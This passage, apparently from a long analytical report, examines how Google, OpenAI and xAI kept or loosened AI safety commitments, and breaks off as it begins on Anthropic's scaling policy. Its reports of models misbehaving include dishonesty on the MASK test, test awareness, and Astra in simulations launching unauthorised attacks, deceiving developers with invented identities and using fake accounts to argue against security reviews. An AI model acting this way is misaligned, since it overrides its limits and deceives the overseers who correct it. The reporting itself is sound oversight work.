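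The pledge may have lasted only as long as employees had bargaining power, and there is decent evidence for this. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had made it harder to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protest. Google never announced the classified deal internally, so some employees did not know there was a deal to oppose.

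Employees were already failing to change Google's government business by June 2020, when the company refused their demand to stop selling to the police (Fortune, 2020). Yet the list of prohibited AI uses stayed on Google's website for over four more years. It probably lasted because it restricted Google little, with qualifiers that left room for Nimbus and other cloud contracts, and because deleting it would have brought bad publicity. Once Google wanted the freedom to do more military work, employees had no formal power to stop it.

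Some employees still had leverage. Competitors were recruiting Google's leading AI researchers, and the company was paying some staff large bonuses to stay. Turner guessed that Dean alone might change Pichai's mind by threatening to resign, and organised a petition of about 250 colleagues to encourage Dean. There is no public sign that Dean made such a threat. There may also have been fewer signatures in 2026 than in 2018 because fewer employees objected to military work, rather than because more of them were afraid to say so.

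In March 2026 The New York Times, quoted by Turner, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven after the 2018 protest and might back out again.

DeepMind employees in London began a union drive in May 2026, which Nolan traces to the deletion of the pledge. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot whose result would legally bind Google. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. A new law has also given union recruiters easier access to Google's British offices, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

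Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organisers expect a vote soon and want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that lets armies automate killing. If they won this right in a collective agreement, Google would normally have to negotiate with the union to change it, whereas it could delete the 2018 list on its own. But the agreement would cover only about 1,000 to 1,200 people in London, and Google could have its staff in California do the work they refused.

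## Promised safety reports that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card on 25 March 2025, seven weeks after deleting its pledge on weapons and surveillance. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a model card for it. In August, xAI released a coding model that failed an honesty test, six days after making that test a condition of deployment.

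### What a system card is for

Companies that signed the White House commitments agreed that a safety report should cover the safety evaluations they ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. A fairly full example is the 9 May 2025 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The card reports whether the model reached any of Google's capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", and explains how Google decided. In one set of hacking challenges, for instance, the model solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

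A safety report published after a model's release comes too late to help outsiders judge the release, such as a business deciding whether to build on the model or a government deciding whether to object. A late report does not prove that the company released the model without testing it, because the company may have run the tests before release and written up the results later. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* adds that without a model card, outsiders have no idea whether the company did any safety evaluations.

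### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested its latest AI model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still had not published one a week later. They thought the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model. Google had said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which would bring it under the commitments even on the narrower reading of "the current industry frontier".

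Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card listed the kinds of tests Google had run but gave no results for dangerous capabilities. Google said a report on those was "coming soon". The card gave its other safety results only as changes from an older model. For example, violations of Google's content policies in text had fallen by 3.6 percentage points since Gemini 1.5 Pro. Readers could not tell from the card how often the new model violated those policies or whether it could help someone build a weapon.

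The dangerous-capability results were in the card by 9 May, 45 days after release. Google found that the model had reached none of its critical levels, but it had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyber attacks. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level. Network defenders would have had good reason to want that information in March.

Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It had labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro first "experimental" and then a "preview", and it publishes full technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). The label matters less because Google did not limit the model to a few testers. It offered the preview through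 two of its public services, with some restrictions, and was making it widely available to American college students.

The White House text has no exception for previews, but it sets no deadline either. Google could therefore argue that it kept the promise by publishing a report three weeks after release. That is a fair reading, though it would allow a company to publish after most users had moved on to the next model.

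### Whether Google had finished testing

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April model card "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests, but said it might instead have finished them and now be withholding the results until the model reached all users.

Some of the wording supports his first explanation. In April, Google included its dangerous-capability tests in a list of evaluations "held prior to release". In May, it removed the words "prior to release" and described those tests separately. This may have been ordinary editing, but Google also wrote in May that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. Google would mainly need that argument if it had not yet tested the newer model.

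Google leaves a margin by setting each alert threshold well below the matching critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Suppose, using invented figures, that the critical level is 100 points, the alert threshold is 60, and Gemini 2.0 scored 50. Google could then release Gemini 2.0's successor before testing it, as long as it was confident that the successor would score below 100.

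This is reasonable while capabilities rise gradually, and Gemini 2.5 stayed below the critical levels. But it moved closer to the critical level for cyber attacks, and nobody outside Google could know that until the company published the result.

It is also unclear what part governments played in testing the model. Google had given Britain's AI Safety Institute earlier Gemini models to test, but it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American institute had received this one. Google had promised in Seoul to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments help assess its models. In the May card, Google mentioned outside testers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not name them and reported only its own results.

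In an August 2025 open letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The commitments were voluntary, so the parliamentarians could not compel Google to answer.

### The dispute over Deep Think

Google faced a similar complaint in February 2026 over Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning before it answers. On 12 February it released an updated version for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

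Google's safety framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a watchdog for AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

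A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the watchdog's account of the dispute, Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model and that users had spent a week using a frontier model Google had not announced.

The inference is plausible but unproven. Deep Think uses more computing power on each question, which can raise scores even if the underlying model stays the same. The passage Gallagher quotes also commits Google to evaluations but not to publishing them, and Google says it did some. But Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, includes a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think dated 1 August 2025, so Google had previously thought the mode deserved its own report. A score jump this large also makes relying on a predecessor's tests harder to justify,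 although ARC-AGI-2 does not directly measure dangerous abilities.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. Its spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo explained the omission to TechCrunch by saying that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to an excerpt in AllSides (2025). Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI based this on its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beating GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models two days after GPT-4.1.

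This excuse may hold if the White House commitments refer to the frontier at the time of each release, but not if they refer to the frontier of July 2023. GPT-4.1 was clearly ahead of the 2023 frontier, because it improved on GPT-4o, which had succeeded GPT-4. OpenAI advertised the improvement, reporting that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time.

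A model's capability rank among a company's models is a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, but below the level at which it would have considered the model unsafe to release. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, and without a report, outsiders could not tell whether it had crossed that level, even knowing that OpenAI had a stronger model.

OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May. OpenAI's head of safety systems argued that the model's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of frontier models, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The company also launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for its test results, and promised to publish more often.

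Some results for GPT-4.1 did come out. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the model scored 0.96 out of 1 at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test. These scores measure how well the model's safeguards hold, not how much it could help someone build a weapon if those safeguards failed.

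Two outside teams, one led by the Oxford researcher Owain Evans and one at the security start-up SplxAI, separately found signs that GPT-4.1 might be less well aligned than GPT-4o, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *GPT 4.1*. A system card might also have missed this, but readers would have known what OpenAI had looked for. OpenAI scheduled the model to be retired from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If the White House commitments covered GPT-4.1, OpenAI did not meet its commitment to publish a safety report for the model.

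### Other late reports

In 2025, OpenAI published a system card for Deep Research, a tool that carries out online research for users, weeks after releasing it. It published the card for o3 and o4-mini more promptly. xAI released Grok 4 that July with no safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*) and published a card in August. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but it was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

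| Model | Released | First safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later, without dangerous-capability results |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | With the release |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About six weeks later |

xAI also edited the Grok 4 card without announcing it. The first version credited the UK AI Security Institute, the renamed AI Safety Institute, with outside tests of the model's hacking ability. Within two days xAI had removed the institute's name but kept the claim that outside tests showed the model to be weaker than a human professional. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, noticed that the date on the card had not changed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the institute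 preferring not to be named, but the edit left readers with no way of knowing who had done the tests.

### xAI's framework and its honesty test

In Seoul, xAI promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. xAI (2025) published an eight-page draft dated the same day. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it did not restrict anything the company was already selling or building. Its thresholds were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside them. xAI said it planned to release an updated version within three months.

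xAI missed that date. The Midas Project complained that the draft also failed to explain how xAI would identify and implement safeguards, a central part of the commitment it had signed in Seoul, according to a press report from May, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*.

xAI (2025) published a full framework on 20 August, more than three months after its own deadline and six months after the summit. For the risk of losing control of an AI system, it set one numerical rule, which made deployment depend on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

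MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Testers ask a question neutrally, then ask it again in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie. In an example from the AI Lab Watch post, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Answering yes counts as a lie if the model answered no to the neutral question.

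The test has 1,000 questions, so a model could lie on 499 of them and pass. It could also evade or refuse to answer the rest, because neither counts as a lie. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%.

On 26 August the company published xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). The new model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%.

### xAI's defence

xAI wrote in the card that it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It added that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking. It thought the high score might come partly from safety training, which taught the model to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests.

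The rule has no exception for coding models or weaker ones. The closest thing to one is a passage elsewhere in the framework, where xAI says that for "a particular modality and/or type of release" the benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. xAI could have tried to rely on this passage, but in the card it neither mentions the rule nor weighs any benefits against it. The passage's example is also much narrower than the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI offered to business customers and to the public through other companies' products. In the example, a developer releases a model with dangerous cyber abilities to certain trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers.

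xAI's claim about how people would use the model was shaky too, since it acknowledged in the same card that the model could work as a general-purpose chatbot. Coding is not obviously a safer use either. A coding agent edits files and runs programs, so it has more opportunity to cause damage than a chatbot. If it falsely reports that its code has passed a security check, the user may install software that attackers can break into. Gallagher likewise argues that the risk of losing control is greater in such applications.

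xAI could have made a better argument, which is that MASK is a poor measure of this risk. A model that tells a tourist about mammoths may simply be playing the part that the test assigned it. The AI Lab Watch post, though scathing about xAI, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The release therefore probably did little harm. But xAI had chosen both the test and the limit itself, and it set the limit aside within a week.

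xAI could not use the coding argument for Grok 4 Fast, a general-purpose model that it reported on in September. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model lied on 47% of the questions when it reasoned before answering and on 63% when it did not. xAI offered both modes and had never specified which one the limit applied to. It found that a short instruction to be truthful lowered the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, which would still have left the mode without reasoning above the limit.

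xAI wrote in its August framework that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users. In the Grok 4 Fast card, it claimed to have adopted this measure but also disclosed that the deployed instructions contained no such explicit line. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

xAI (2025) repeated the MASK rule word for word in a framework dated 30 December 2025, which it wrote to comply with California's new law. Six months later, xAI (2026) replaced that document with one that contains no numerical limits. This removed both the MASK rule and a rule that models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable" after considering all the evidence. It did not mention in the new framework that it had dropped the old limits. xAI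 thus broke its honesty rule in August 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026.

### Who decides what a promise covers

Google, OpenAI and xAI each defended a release by deciding for itself what its promise covered. Google did not count a preview as a full release, OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and xAI decided that its honesty rule mattered less for coding. The wording of Google's and OpenAI's promises gave some support to their interpretations, but xAI's rule contained no exception for coding.

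Labs need some boundary, because running every dangerous-capability test on each of their many minor releases would take specialists away from the models that most need their attention. But these labels are a poor guide to danger. Someone planning an attack gets the same help from a preview as from an identical finished product, and a model less capable than its developer's best may still be capable enough to cause serious harm.

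A boundary based on measured ability would make more sense, especially if the company set it before knowing which releases it would delay. Google's alert thresholds are a reasonable attempt at this. Outsiders still depend on Google to publish the scores and to run new tests after a large improvement, even when the product keeps its old name.

### Reporting by late 2026

By 2026, system cards for major models had become fairly routine, and the law now requires some of this reporting. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a card, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) cites that year's system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and for several of Anthropic's Claude models.

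xAI has improved a great deal since it released Grok 4 with no report. Its Grok 4.6 card, dated 12 August 2026, runs to 41 pages, covers jailbreaks and requests for help with weapons, and lists later corrections. xAI published it before adding the model to its consumer apps, although developers and users of the coding tool Cursor already had access.

But readers still depend on the company's choice of tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) had already used a modified version of MASK in April. For Grok 4.6, xAI used a version called MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, and reported a dishonesty rate of 1.90%. The change is sensible because it deals with the mammoth problem, but it means nobody can compare the new score with the 71.9% of a year earlier. xAI also no longer has a published limit on either score.

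## OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its safety framework

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, had a rule that tied releases to scores. OpenAI dropped that rule more than a year before xAI dropped its numerical limits. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework, a beta, on 18 December 2023. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed on 15 April 2025, the day after the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

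OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that its models had so far been too weak to cause severe harm, even without safeguards, but that this would soon change. It therefore needed to plan safeguards as well as measure its models' abilities. It also wanted tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

### The rule for releasing a model

Under the beta version of the framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

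Version 2 has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

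Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models. This overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. Under either version, OpenAI could release a model that could help someone make a weapon if the safeguards were good enough.

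OpenAI made a bigger change to how it would show that its protections were good enough. Under the beta, it would run the same tests again on the model with its safeguards. If a model answered 80% of a set of weapons questions before safety training and 10% afterwards, the second score would count towards its rating. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed, with some justification, because a model that refuses its testers may still answer someone who has found a jailbreak. Under version 2, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the evidence that it works.

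This is probably a better way to study safeguards, but the promise is harder to check because OpenAI does not say how low the remaining risk must be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version "clearly better but underspecified" and argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance.

| Subject | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 | Effect |
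|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Medium or below after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Harder to check |
| Development of Critical models | Only if safeguards lower the rating to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | Clearer |
| Misaligned models inside OpenAI | Evidence of alignment needed only at critical | Safeguards also needed for large-scale internal use of models rated High for cyber security | Stronger |
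| Critical cyber ability | Working attacks "across all software projects" | Working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stronger |
| Letting anyone make a known weapon of mass destruction | Critical | High, for biological and chemical weapons | Weaker |
| Models that escape or copy themselves | Critical | Studied, with no threshold | Weaker |
| Persuasion | Rated for every model | Removed | Weaker |
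| Fine-tuned models | Tested | Tested in some circumstances | Weaker |
| Outside audits | Promised | If OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | Weaker |
| Final decision | OpenAI's leadership, subject to the board | The same | Unchanged |

Some of the weakened thresholds attracted little attention, including the one for self-replication. Under the beta, a model was rated critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, or survive and replicate on the internet with minimal instruction. In version 2, OpenAI moved self-replication to its "research categories", which it studies without setting a point at which it must stop. It reasoned that nobody yet understood how these dangers would arise well enough to track them as closely as the others. The old threshold would have required OpenAI to act even if that is true.

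OpenAI also raised the threshold for critical risk from AI that improves itself. Under the beta, a model was critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result. Version 2 requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. OpenAI acknowledges that the second criterion is a lagging indicator, so months of very fast progress might pass before it is met.

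The stronger cyber threshold mattered in 2026. Few models could ever break into all software, so the old wording might not have applied until long after a model became dangerous.

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. These rules were the same under the beta.

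The rewrite made smaller changes to these checks. Leadership no longer has to consult the board about who sits on the group, and OpenAI has "deprioritized" the yearly safety drills it had planned for emergencies. But employees can now request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, and OpenAI must investigate reports that it has broken the policy.

### Fine-tuned models and shorter tests

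OpenAI promised in the beta version of its framework to test models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of specialised examples. A biologist with bad intentions might fine-tune a model on laboratory protocols and get better help than the ordinary version gives.

Version 2 of the framework requires tests on a model that almost never refuses, but OpenAI will tailor further steps to the access it expects users to have, such as fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. This approach is reasonable for people who can reach a model only through ChatGPT, because they cannot retrain it. It offers less protection against someone who steals the weights.

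Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though Goldman and Kahn report that he was happy overall that it had updated the framework. "Quietly" is a fair description. OpenAI listed twelve changes at the back of the document, and in the relevant entry it promises "more detail" on how it brings out a model's abilities. By Zhu's test, this change was partly announced, since readers would learn its subject but not its direction. The list omits the weaker promise on outside audits, so that change counts as silent.

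Four days before the rewrite, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

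Version 2 of the framework requires automated tests for every model it covers, while slower "deep dives", such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies, are done if the Safety Advisory Group requests them. Automation can save a lot of time on question-and-answer tests, but it can't do much to speed up an expert's search for unforeseen dangers. Neither version sets a minimum testing period, so testing a model for only a few days doesn't violate the framework. Version 2 also dropped the beta's requirement to run new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

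### Dropping persuasion

Under the beta version of the framework, a model was high risk if it could persuade people as effectively as someone able to change opinion across a whole country. It was critical risk if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI stopped testing for either level in April 2025. It said it would instead restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, set rules for how its models behave, and investigate misuse.

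OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework mainly because it did not fit the new criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It also thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. One safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found this reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release and less clear-cut than a weapons attack.

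Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings, said the change ignored people who are easier to manipulate, such as children. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, argues that society could not cope with a model at the critical level even with warning, so a developer needs to look for the ability long before then.

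The anonymous researcher's argument is strong for ordinary propaganda, where a model's effect depends on who uses it and how many people they reach. It is much weaker for the beta's critical level. A model that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything could probably cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it, and could also persuade its overseers not to stop it. Such a model is hard to measure, which is a reason to develop better tests.

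Legal requirements later led OpenAI to address part of the subject again. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets Californian and European rules and covers "harmful manipulation" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still bases its management of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

### The competitor clause

OpenAI also made its safeguards conditional on what other companies do. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", it wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements". The clause in the framework itself covers both High and Critical models. OpenAI set four conditions:

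1. it must rigorously confirm that the risk has actually changed;
2. it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
3. it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival lets anyone download a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's similarly capable model refuses dangerous requests, monitors conversations, and gives fuller answers on biology only to researchers who have proved their identity. Customers dislike the identity checks, and OpenAI considers dropping them.

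To confirm that the risk has changed, OpenAI would have to test the rival's model and show that it reaches the High capability level and has weaker safeguards. This would be fairly easy for a downloadable model, because users can strip out its safeguards. It would be much harder if the rival ran the model on its own servers, where OpenAI could not see how the rival monitored it.

The effect on overall risk is harder to judge. Suppose the identity checks turn away ten malicious people a year. If all ten can get the same help from the rival, dropping the checks adds almost no risk. But if four of them lack the skill or equipment to run a downloaded model, dropping the checks gives those four advice on making a weapon. OpenAI would have to decide whether that increase was "meaningful", and the framework sets no numerical threshold.

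OpenAI would then have to tell the public about the adjustment. It said in its announcement that it would do so beforehand, but the framework gives no timing. The last condition would be easy to meet, because a model that still refuses some requests is more protective than one with no working safeguards.

The Safety Advisory Group would assess these conditions, and the chief executive would decide unless the board intervened. Outsiders could check that an announcement had appeared and examine whatever information OpenAI shared, but they would have no say in whether the other conditions had been met.

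Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said of the clause that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought it showed that competition governed the company's decisions. OpenAI says it included the fourth condition to avoid such a race. The condition stops OpenAI from becoming less careful than its rival, but if every lab adopted the same clause, all the others could lower their standards to just above those of the least careful one.

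There is a good argument for the competitor clause. Once dangerous help is freely available, one company's restrictions may inconvenience thousands of honest researchers and stop hardly anyone else. The argument is strongest for downloadable models, which nobody can recall. If a rival could still withdraw its model, or a government could force it to, OpenAI would do better to keep its safeguards and press for withdrawal. Anthropic also has competitor provisions. OpenAI did not invoke its clause in the posts it published in August and September 2026 about its most dangerous model.

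### GPT-5.3-Codex and one row of a table

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. It said this also broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

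The dispute is about one row of a table in version 2. The column of required safeguards requires High-standard protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for cyber security, with no other condition. In the next column, which describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that such a model could evade its controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

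OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it interprets it as requiring the safeguards only if a model has both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. Citing indirect tests and its experts' judgement, it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

The critics' reading of the row itself is better, because a description of a risk does not normally limit a requirement in the next column. OpenAI's reading has some support in an appendix, which lists several ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including showing that it cannot act autonomously. So OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied and tried to meet it with the same evidence. It would then have had to defend that evidence in a Safeguards Report, and OpenAI had itself listed long-range autonomy among the dangers it did not yet understand well enough to track.

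The critics' case also has a gap, because it depends on OpenAI having used the model on a large scale internally. The requirement covers use inside the company, so a public release would not by itself trigger it. OpenAI's engineers very likely did use their new coding model that widely. Either way, OpenAI could have clarified its table before the release.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

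OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company linked the slowdown to Astra and to the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had played no part. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI took these expensive measures while competing for customers, which is good evidence that the framework and the company's concern about safety could affect its behaviour.

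By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how experts set the model to work on a well-protected web browser, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August. It still judged its safeguards good enough for release, but at first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

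Whether OpenAI followed the framework is less clear. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it details only the safeguards that High models need. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and stopped parts of it, but continued other parts under the new rules. It probably complied if the measures it described in August count as specifying a Critical standard, but it did not if the standard had to be in the framework.

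OpenAI had also written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August it said it would "evolve" the framework, which Constantin (2026) reported as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 version, so it released its first Critical model under the framework it had expected to update by then. It does not appear to have published a third version since.

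OpenAI's evidence that GPT-6 Astra was aligned looked strong. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But on 28 September, after Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute published less reassuring results, described in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). In the institute's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than previous OpenAI models had. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

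Astra often showed signs of recognising that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in real work. The institute's Robert Kirk still found the results concerning, because the model was unsure whether the setting was simulated and attacked even targets it had described as real. OpenAI's own tests are open to the same doubt, since a model may behave well because it detects signs of a test.

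### The model OpenAI shelved

The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two tests. One measured whether it stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it honestly reported what it had done.

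The framework probably did not force OpenAI to cancel the launch. It lets the company address the danger of a misaligned model with one or more kinds of evidence, so OpenAI might have argued that monitoring made up for the poor results. OpenAI chose a stricter course, which hurt the company. Jackson notes that the news came the day before its annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He dismisses the idea that OpenAI cancelled the launch for publicity, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

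Jackson gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not make the decision. Another chief executive, or the same one under more pressure, could look at similar results and release the model. OpenAI also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and outsiders would have to trust the company to fix the problems.

In November OpenAI began a pilot that places outside assessors inside the company, partly providing the access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings could make a bad decision harder to hide, but the chief executive would still make the decision under version 2.

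## Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards fell behind

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to put the safeguards for each AI Safety Level in place before it trained or deployed a model capable enough to need them. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause work on its own models. Anthropic described the policy, in a passage quoted by GovAI, as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures that kept the risks acceptable.

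The promise did not depend on what other companies did. If tests during a training run had shown that a model could soon help a novice make a biological weapon, and Anthropic had needed three more months to secure the model's weights, the 2023 policy would have required it to stop for those three months, even if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime. The policy made an exception for competitors' actions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent.

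In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause. It had already revised the policy three times, and the first revision had made the promise much weaker than many readers realised.

### Looser tests and a wider exception

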